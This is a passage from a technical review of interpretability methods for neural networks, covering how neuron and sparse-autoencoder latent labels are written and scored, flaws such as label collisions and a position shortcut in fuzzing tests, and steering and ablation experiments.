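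When the researchers instead chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words in the test sentences, the effects were much larger, and in the first layer the best fifth of the neurons accounted for 80% of the total. The explanations had therefore missed neurons that a simple correlation could find. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer, so part of the failure may come from trying to explain neurons one at a time, which better labels would not fix.

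## Language models as explainers and as judges of explanations

GPT-4's errors show that replacing human readers with a program does not by itself make labels reliable. Using a program may not remove the human prior either, because so far programs that label units have taken their concepts either from a list that people wrote or from a language model that learned from human text.

### Labels from a fixed list

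Network Dissection returns the best match from its list of annotated concepts, even if the match is poor and the right concept isn't on the list.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the list of concepts but let a program combine them with AND, OR and NOT. They studied 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes, using 1,105 concepts. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an overlap score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball fields and tennis courts but excluded football fields, scored 0.17, so the neuron apparently responds to most kinds of sports field. The average score over all neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099. Some of this increase is automatic, because allowing longer formulas can only raise the best available score or leave it unchanged.

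For another neuron, the program returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas looked at the images and recognised vertical rails. The program had found suitable images but could not return this concept because nobody had annotated it. Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons in this way and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. That judgement has the same weakness as reading top examples, since a reader who didn't notice the rails would have counted this neuron among the 31%.

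The list also affects which neurons look interpretable. Mu and Andreas applied the method to a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, using a list of common words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap. The better a formula matched a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (correlation −0.60). In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31. This is probably because the language list contained only shallow properties, so the neurons it explained well were those that followed shallow rules.

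### Labels from a language model

A language-model explainer can write any phrase, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. But it learned its concepts from human text, and its prompt reflects the expectations of whoever wrote it. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), for example, prompts the explainer for a phrase, preferably of two to six words, and tells it to expect words and formatting in the early layers, reasoning and style in the middle layers, and answer formats near the end. The explainer is supposed to use these expectations only to break ties, but several labels often fit the examples equally well, and the expectations then decide the label. With this prompt, the explainer can also decline to give a label, which Network Dissection cannot do.

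A prior can also enter when researchers select units. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a language model first judges whether a latent relates to any of the topics under study, and the program drops unrelated latents before the explanation step. This saves effort in a study of particular topics, but the remaining latents will naturally seem to be about those topics.

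No published study seems to have tested whether explainers prefer familiar or generic labels when an unfamiliar or more specific one fits a unit equally well. The closest evidence is about classification. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two properties predicted the labels equally well, then checked which property the models used on new inputs. The models strongly preferred sentiment to surface properties such as punctuation. Instructions could shift a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

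Choosing between sentiment and punctuation is like choosing between song titles and nested quotation marks. Llama labeled a latent that responds to the word "trainers" as "nouns denoting people who train others", which looks like the same preference for meaning over form. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and the experiment didn't involve writing explanations. Researchers could test this directly by creating artificial units whose functions they choose, showing the explainer examples that fit two labels equally well, and counting how often it writes the more familiar one.

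Familiarity with published research is another kind of prior. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 tools for running its own experiments and asked it to explain network components that researchers had already described in six studies. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but it showed signs of having memorised at least one study and could guess other results from superficial cues. The published descriptions weren't entirely reliable. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An explainer that repeats a published description will score well for agreeing with people even if the description is wrong.

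Some recent explainers do not read examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a latent's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the model's later layers to describe that direction in words. Misleading examples could still affect its explanations, because the training labels come from Neuronpedia, where an explainer wrote them from top examples. The researchers also kept only latents whose examples another language model judged to share a coherent pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026) likewise begins its training with Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote.

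Meng and colleagues measure success by how often the new label agrees with Neuronpedia's. For test latents that met the same standard as the training set, their best model's labels agreed 52% of the time. They acknowledge that agreement does not establish that a label is correct. If the new label is right and the old one is an illusion, the disagreement still counts as a failure.

### Many latents with one label

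Short labels can be accurate but too generic to identify a latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand. The labels averaged 2.98 words, and there were only 235 different ones. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns".

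McCann measures the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 latents takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If nₐ latents have the label a, the uncertainty that remains after someone reads a label is, on average,

H = Σ (nₐ / 722) × log₂ nₐ ≈ 2.85 bits

This is equivalent to choosing among about seven latents. The experts sometimes knew more than their labels show. They noted that some of the "plural nouns" latents were active in algebra or in scientific writing, and more than half of the 70 notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". A library that keeps only the short label omits these exceptions.

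The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for latents in general. The most common labels are nearly all about grammatical number or gender, and McCann notes that many of the Gemma latents come from the same conceptual region. A model may also represent plural nouns in several layers, and then the repeated label is correct. McCann expects duplicates to be more common among machine-written labels but does not measure this. Exact duplicates might instead be rarer, because a language model can describe the same idea in many ways.

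A detection score measures how well a label fits one latent's activations, so it cannot reveal collisions, where the label fits another latent equally well. McCann proposes giving the judge two texts, one that activates only the latent in question and one that activates only a similar latent, and asking which one fits the label better. If "plural nouns" describes both latents equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not run this test. Another proposal, which takes less computation, is to divide each detection score by the number of latents with the same label, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by varying its wording.

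### Sanity checks for the measures

Even for a single unit, some measures hardly change when a label becomes much too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets. The neuron activates on test images of two dogs and a cat, but not on those of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
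| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision. Only the overlap score, which Network Dissection uses, gives "pet" the single highest score.

The researchers turned this into two tests. They took units with a known or well-matched concept and labelled the inputs that showed it. The missing-labels test removes half of these labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the explanation were too broad. A measure passes a test if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of the units. Of the 18 measures, only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap and the area under the precision-recall curve clearly passed both.

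Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on one input in 1,000, and its label fits all of these inputs and an equal number of inactive ones. The label's precision is 50% and its F1 score is 0.67. But a judge who follows the label will accept every active input and reject 99.9% of the inactive ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is 0.9995, almost the same as for a perfect label. A detection test with equal numbers of active and randomly chosen inactive texts also measures balanced accuracy, so it will rarely expose a label that is too broad.

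Correlation reliably passes the extra-labels test only if the inputs are a fair sample. When half of them came from the unit's strongest activations, as in OpenAI's simulation test, it passed for only 60% of units. This helps explain why Huang and colleagues found many false positives among explanations that OpenAI had scored above 0.8. Tests on generated inputs have the opposite bias and favour labels that are too narrow, because they do not show which ordinary inputs fit the label.

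The researchers also tested how well each measure ranks correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 on ordinary samples and 0.66 when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most. Precision had failed the missing-labels test but scored 0.80 here, close to F1's 0.81. A measure that fails one test can therefore still be useful, especially when combined with another measure.

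The choice of measure matters more because measures rank units differently. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of interpretability for vision SAEs did not correlate with one another or with an auto-interpretability score.

### A high score without the explanation

A good measure can still mislead if the test items reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, preprint, October 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents from GPT-2 small. In each test, a language model judges the marked tokens in 25 short texts, of which 20 activate the latent and 5 do not.

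The way Neuronpedia's software prepares the texts reveals which ones activate the latent:

1. It crops each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91% of these texts, the peak is exactly on the ninth token, at the centre.
2. It marks every token with an activation of at least 30% of the text's maximum, so the centre token nearly always has a mark.
3. In texts that do not activate the latent, it chooses tokens at random, but it restarts the random number generator from the same point each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every text, and almost never at the centre.
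4. It also gives these texts more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

Someone could therefore answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, without reading the explanation or the text. Chen compared this rule with the language models' stored answers in 1,001 tests.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check whether the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Check only the number of marks | 0.969 |
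| Language models that read the explanation | 0.838 |

These figures depend on marks that Chen reconstructed from the software's code, because Neuronpedia did not store the originals. Chen also had to infer which version of the code had produced the tests. If the marks in non-activating texts fell at random positions instead, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is not a significant advantage. The rule that counts marks does not depend on their positions, so this uncertainty hardly affects it.

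The result also does not show that the language models used the shortcut. For the first 50 latents, each model had only 16 texts in which the centre rule gave the wrong answer. The models usually answered these correctly, which suggests they were not following the centre mark, but 16 texts are too few to be sure. The models were somewhat more accurate for latents on which counting marks worked better, so they may have used the number of marks, a question Chen leaves open.

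Other software has similar problems. Delphi, the program that Paulo and colleagues released for explaining latents, no longer centres its texts by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating texts. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on texts that Chen prepared with the program. The explainer had also already seen ten of the 50 activating texts in each test. OpenAI's simulation data list the five texts that most strongly activate each neuron first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five texts had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut because it did not see the order.

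### Whether the shortcut changes the ranking

If the shortcut raises every latent's score by about the same amount, researchers can still use the scores to compare latents. Chen planned a test of this in advance, with simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 49 latents on Neuronpedia's cropped texts and on longer excerpts cut at random points so that the peak could fall anywhere in them.

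Jev's average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking of latents was fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. The scores on the cropped texts were less closely related to how well the centre rule worked (0.51). By the criterion Chen had set beforehand, the test did not show that the flaw reorders latents.

This does not rule out a smaller effect. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings, it detected distortion reliably only if at least 70% of the score came from the shortcut. The test also covered only one scorer, whose maker does not disclose its training data or design, and it used simulation rather than fuzzing.

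Training a scorer on flawed texts is riskier, because it can learn the flaw. Chen trained a small model on cropped texts to predict activations, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model scored 0.438 when trained without explanations, so it could reach most of its score without them.

A language model judging an explanation can also rely on its own knowledge instead of the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) studied tests in which a language model uses an explanation to predict another model's answers. Explanations made little difference, probably because the language model mostly solved the original task itself. Hiding the names of the answer categories prevents this, but an explanation can then score well merely by revealing which category is which.

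### The effect of pipeline settings

Scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the unit. Van der Ben and colleagues, who found little agreement between scores from different corpora or random draws, also varied the explainer and the wording of the explanations. The table again gives the intraclass correlation, where values under 0.5 indicate poor agreement.

| Score | Pythia, new explainer | Apertus, new explainer | Pythia, reworded | Apertus, reworded |
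|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning should barely change its score. This held for simulation and detection, but fuzzing scores were much less stable. One possible reason is that the latents had similar fuzzing scores to begin with. The stability measure is low when scores differ little between latents, even if rewording changes each score only slightly.

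Together, these settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Two SAEs may therefore score differently in two papers only because the researchers ran the tests differently.

Averages over many latents can be steadier than scores for individual latents. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, although the average simulation score varied from 0.567 to 0.705. A researcher who picks the ten best-scoring latents for further study can't rely on steady averages, because the latents at the top changed from one draw to the next. The study tested whether scores are repeatable. A score must be repeatable to measure anything, but a repeatable score could still favour the wrong label.

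### Scoring units without labels

One way to remove the explainer's influence is to evaluate a latent's interpretability without an explanation. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed a judge five texts and asked which one did not belong. Four activated a latent to a similar degree, and the fifth did not activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. To make the odd text harder to spot, they marked random tokens in it, as many as were typically marked in the others.

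Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and were right 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time for texts from the top tenth of activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a language model can reasonably replace a person here. A version that takes less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the texts are, had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores.

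This avoids problems with wording and with the explainer's choice of label, but the judge still has to see what the four texts share. Suppose the judge sees 1, 3, 9, 25 and 40 for the unit from the multiplication network. The first four activate it strongly, but few judges would pick out 40 for the right reason, because few would think of exponents of 3. The unit would seem uninterpretable even though a short formula describes it exactly.

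Texts can also share something that the network doesn't treat as a concept. The top sentences for many random directions in BERT also shared patterns, so a judge would probably find the odd sentence out for those directions. A high score shows that the examples resemble one another in a way the judge can see, but that isn't enough to infer a label.

### Controls that make a score informative

Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score from any rule that ignores the explanation and the text, such as checking the centre token. A score counts as evidence for the explanation only if it is higher than that rule's score, and if it falls to that rule's score or lower when the scorer receives a shuffled explanation, meaning one written for another latent. On the excerpts cut at random points, Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the best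 rule based on position alone scored 0.015. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so the result does not depend entirely on a commercial product.

Random cropping removes only the position shortcut. For fuzzing, Chen suggests marking the non-activating texts with the same distribution of marks as the activating texts, so that no rule based on marks alone could do better than chance. Chen derived this remedy mathematically but has not built or tested it.

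A label can pass both controls and still be wrong. The unit from the addition network that seemed to detect multiples of 8 is an example. If the unit counts as active above 0.9, the label "multiples of 8" has a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on the numbers 0 to 49. With the label "multiples of 7" instead, the score falls to 0.55, so it does depend on the explanation. But over the full range from 0 to 112, the balanced accuracy of "multiples of 8" is only 0.73.

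The controls show that a label contains information about when the unit is active in the test set. Most shuffled labels are easy to outscore because they describe unrelated things. To find out whether "multiples of 8" is better than "a few steps of size 8 from zero, in either direction", a researcher has to score both labels on the same numbers, including some above 49.

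## Interventions that check whether a unit does what its label says

Scoring two labels on the same activations shows which one better predicts when a unit is active, but not what the network does with that activity, which was the open question about OpenAI's full-stop neuron. To find out, researchers change the unit's activity and see how the network's output changes.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes an SAE latent as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the latent is, and the latent adds the decoder vector to the layer's values when it is active. If we replaced a latent's decoder vector in a trained SAE with a random one, the same texts would activate the latent just as strongly, and a reader of those texts would give it the same label. Neurons also have one set of weights that determines their activation and another that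 passes it on to the rest of the network.

### Removing activity and raising it

Ablation removes a unit's activity. For a latent with activation f and decoder direction d, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a text that activates the latent, and record f.
2. Subtract f × d from the layer's values x, which gives x′ = x − fd.
3. Let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Compare the model's predictions for the next token with those from the ordinary run.

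Steering raises the activity instead. The researcher chooses a strength c and replaces x with x′ = x + cd, usually at every token of a neutral prompt such as "I think". The model continues the prompt, and the researcher compares the result with an unsteered continuation. A negative c pushes the model away from what the latent promotes. In a common variant called clamping, the researcher fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value.

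Ablating a latent tests whether the model relied on it for a particular text. Steering tests what the latent can do when forced, possibly at strengths and in texts where it would never be active otherwise. Either method can test a label only if someone first derives a prediction from the label. If the label "coffee" is right, the model should mention coffee less when the latent is removed and more when its activity is increased. If ablation only makes the model's predictions worse in general, that shows the latent matters to the model but doesn't support the label.

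### Coffee, coffins and pigeons

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared labels, activations and steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B. They used one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, and each SAE had 32,768 latents. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels from examples.

One latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved as its label predicted. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Steering changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Negative steering removed coffee from a sentence about a crop grown mainly in Brazil.

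Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the researchers steered it negatively on a sentence about a funeral, the model replaced "coffin" with the near-synonym "casket", so the latent seems to affect a string of letters rather than a concept. Testing the word "coffin" would have been enough to expose the mistake in the label. A latent labelled as the word "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was also active on photographic exposure, and negative steering suppressed the word "exposure" there too. In all three cases, the activations and steering effects match each other but not the label.

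In other cases, steering had effects that neither the label nor the activations would suggest. The unsteered model named baseball as its favourite sport. Steering a tennis latent at a strength of 1 changed the answer to soccer, and only a strength of 2 produced tennis. The soccer answer may be due to chance, because the model chose its words partly at random and weak steering in almost any direction might replace one sport with another. Steering random latents by the same amount would show how often this happens. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect of a latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics". This latent was active on "Racing Pigeon", but steering it at strengths of 2, 5 and 10 made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird.

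The labels were also poor at distinguishing similar latents. Layer 18 had five latents whose labels mentioned coffee or something close to it, and the researchers wrote a list of ten terms to match each label. After rescaling, only two of the five lists got their strongest response from the latent they were written for.

Some activation patterns were missing from the labels entirely. A latent labelled as mentions of climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens. Other latents responded much more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word. One of these, labelled "monetary values and financial information", still steered the model towards that subject, so its label described its effect better than its inputs.

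Ronge and colleagues chose these latents as cautionary examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on labels to control a model.

### Labels built from effects on the output

A label can instead be based on what a unit does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to produce such labels. The first, vocabulary projection, multiplies the unit's output direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final values into a score for each token. This single multiplication shows which tokens the unit would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly. The second, token change, raises the unit's activity on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most on average.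 In both methods, GPT-4o mini then writes a description from the list of tokens.

In the paper's leading example, a latent's top examples are about business competition, and the tokens it promotes are forms of "war" in several languages. The two descriptions together suggest, as neither does alone, that the latent helps the model produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "trade war".

The researchers tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. For the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts by steering the unit and two more by steering two random other units, then asked a language model which set matched the description. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

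The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed. "Main stream" means the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. For the combined descriptions, the explainer received the top examples and both lists of tokens.

| Units | Test | Top examples | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 latents, main stream | Input | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 66.6 |
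| | Output | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 latents, feed-forward layers | Input | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 | 55.7 |
| | Output | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 latents, main stream | Input | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 36.0 |
| | Output | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct neurons | Input | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 | 86.2 |
| | Output | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |

For the latents in Gemma's feed-forward layers, descriptions based on top examples barely beat guessing on the output test. Combining the evidence improved both scores for Gemma. The paper claims that output-based descriptions do best on the output test for every model and type of unit, but its own figures show that, for Llama's latents, top examples did as well as token change and better than vocabulary projection. For Llama's neurons, vocabulary projection did better on the output test than the combined evidence.

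The input test is also lenient. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the description "animals" could pass because one of the five sentences mentions a dog. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy. Vocabulary-based methods can't easily describe a unit that tracks something like position in a text.

The researchers read the input and output descriptions side by side for 100 Gemma latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. They judged the two descriptions to be similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Agreement is probably lower for latents in general, because the sample excluded descriptions that failed a test.

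Output-based methods can also find inputs that activate seemingly dead latents. For 1,850 Gemma latents that Neuronpedia lists as dead, the researchers wrote prompts from the tokens each latent promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just an opening marker and one token, so they show that a latent can be active, but not that it does anything in ordinary text.

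Human prior bias can also affect these descriptions. A list of fifty promoted tokens is another set of top examples, and the explainer still has to decide what the tokens have in common.

### Reading a latent from its weights

Liu and Deng remove the explainer from most of this process. They compare a latent's encoder vector with the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input to find the tokens the latent responds to. They compare its decoder vector with the vectors that score tokens at the output to find the tokens it promotes. They count a latent as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

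On the output side, about 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three criteria. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, each of which the researchers set at the median for one layer, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass. The pattern across layers depended much less on the cut-offs. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any latents in the early layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but over half of those in the last layer did. Latents that recognised a coherent group were common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

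The word "semantic" is used loosely here, since one latent that passed promotes "ex", "Ex", "EX" and "exh", which have similar spellings but no obvious shared meaning. The spelling criterion favours such latents over ones that promote synonyms, although a latent for "freezer", "ice" and "frozen" also passed.

To check the predictions made from the weights, the researchers ablated semantic latents on the texts that activated them most. They paired each one with a non-semantic latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the semantic latent affected the predicted token's score more than removing the non-semantic one. Some effect was likely because they had chosen latents whose decoder vectors point towards particular tokens, but later layers could have cancelled it.

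Other latents mainly affect attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier in the text. Such a latent can change a token's query, which helps determine which earlier tokens it attends to, or change how strongly later tokens attend to it. In the ablation tests, removing a latent identified from the weights as changing queries typically had at least 43 times the effect of removing its matched partner. These latents need not promote any recognisable group of tokens, but their top examples may still share a topic. An interpreter who names that topic will miss what the latent does.

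### Images with a latent turned up or down

With image models, researchers can turn the result of an intervention back into a picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, did this to separate properties that always occur together in the top images. A vision transformer represents each small patch of an image by a vector h. If a latent has activation z and decoder direction w in that patch, the researchers replace h with

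h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Setting γ to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, a lower value suppresses the latent, and a higher value amplifies it. A separate network then generates an image from the altered patches. The top photographs for one latent showed birds and suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Amplifying the latent turned the tail bright white, which supported the colour interpretation.

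To measure how much such images help, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, different kinds of evidence about a latent. It then had to say which of two new photographs activated the latent more. The photographs were similar overall, and guessing would be right half the time. The benchmark has 1,000 latents with five pairs each. These are the accuracies for latents from DINOv3:

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
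|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to the top images improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, including those for a second vision model, SigLIP 2. The exception was ImageNet with DINOv3, where accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Averaged over all eight settings, reconstructions added 0.8 points, while ordinary photographs that weakly activate the latent added 5.0. Someone with limited time would therefore do better to start with low-activation images, which require no intervention.

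Reconstructions are also imperfect evidence. Interventions on single patch latents changed the latent's activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The network that generates the images has also learned what photographs usually look like, so it may add details unrelated to the latent.

### How interventions mislead

Steering results depend on the steering strength. Ronge and colleagues steered a latent labelled as the effects of coffee on health. The model named coffee as its favourite drink at a strength of 5 but hot tea at 6 and 8, and at 8 its grammar also began to fail. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing strengths for each unit that change the model's next-token predictions by the same fixed amount. Ablation can miss a unit's real function if another part of the model takes over that function when the unit is removed.

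An intervention can also produce the predicted change by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for subspace patching, which copies the activation along a direction from one run of a model into another. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values. The first equals x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but if it weren't, twice its value would be added to the output. The third equals x and is added to the output. Patching the direction with equal weights on the first two values from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch changes the output only through the second value, a pathway that is dormant in every ordinary run, yet the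 result makes the direction seem to carry the input. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that such effects are facts about distributed representations and not illusions. They calculate that the proposed test for an illusion would also reject the third hidden value, which does carry the input. They add that in GPT-2's feed-forward layers the patches produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. The error Makelov and colleagues describe is mistaking behaviour created by the intervention for the model's own, which differs from the error behind illusions from dataset examples, where the interpreter extends a pattern in the model's ordinary behaviour too far.

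### Right about inputs and wrong about effects

Interventions and tests on new inputs often lead to the same correction. For example, giving the model the word "coffin" and steering the "coff" latent both show that the label "references to coffee" is wrong. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave Gemma's latents descriptions that did better on both kinds of test.

The input and output tests give different results for many other labels. Descriptions of Llama's neurons based on top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time and the output test 36.9% of the time. The two tests differ in difficulty, but 36.9% is close to guessing. Huang and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-2 neurons whose labels mentioned a concept mostly had no more influence on it than random neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues' finding that several input-based scores correlate negatively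 with an intervention-based score.

Some mismatch between what activates a unit and what it promotes is likely, because a language model has to predict the next token. A unit that recognises one thing will often promote whatever tends to follow it. The latent that is active on business competition promotes "war" because that word often comes next. "Competitive bidding" correctly describes when this latent is active, but someone who steers it expecting more text about auctions may get text about battles instead.

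How strongly a unit activates is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Ronge and colleagues cite *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. In that study, the effect of removing a latent correlated much less with the latent's activation than with an estimate that took its decoder weights into account.

A large effect also does not confirm a label. Removing the waves from the network for addition modulo 113 reduced its performance to chance, so ablating units like the one that seemed to detect multiples of 8 would show that the network depends on them. But that unit's activation is 1 on 0 and −1 on 4, so removing it changes the layer's values by the same amount for both, in opposite directions. If the label were right, removing the unit would affect only 0 of these two numbers. A researcher who measured only the total loss of accuracy would miss this.
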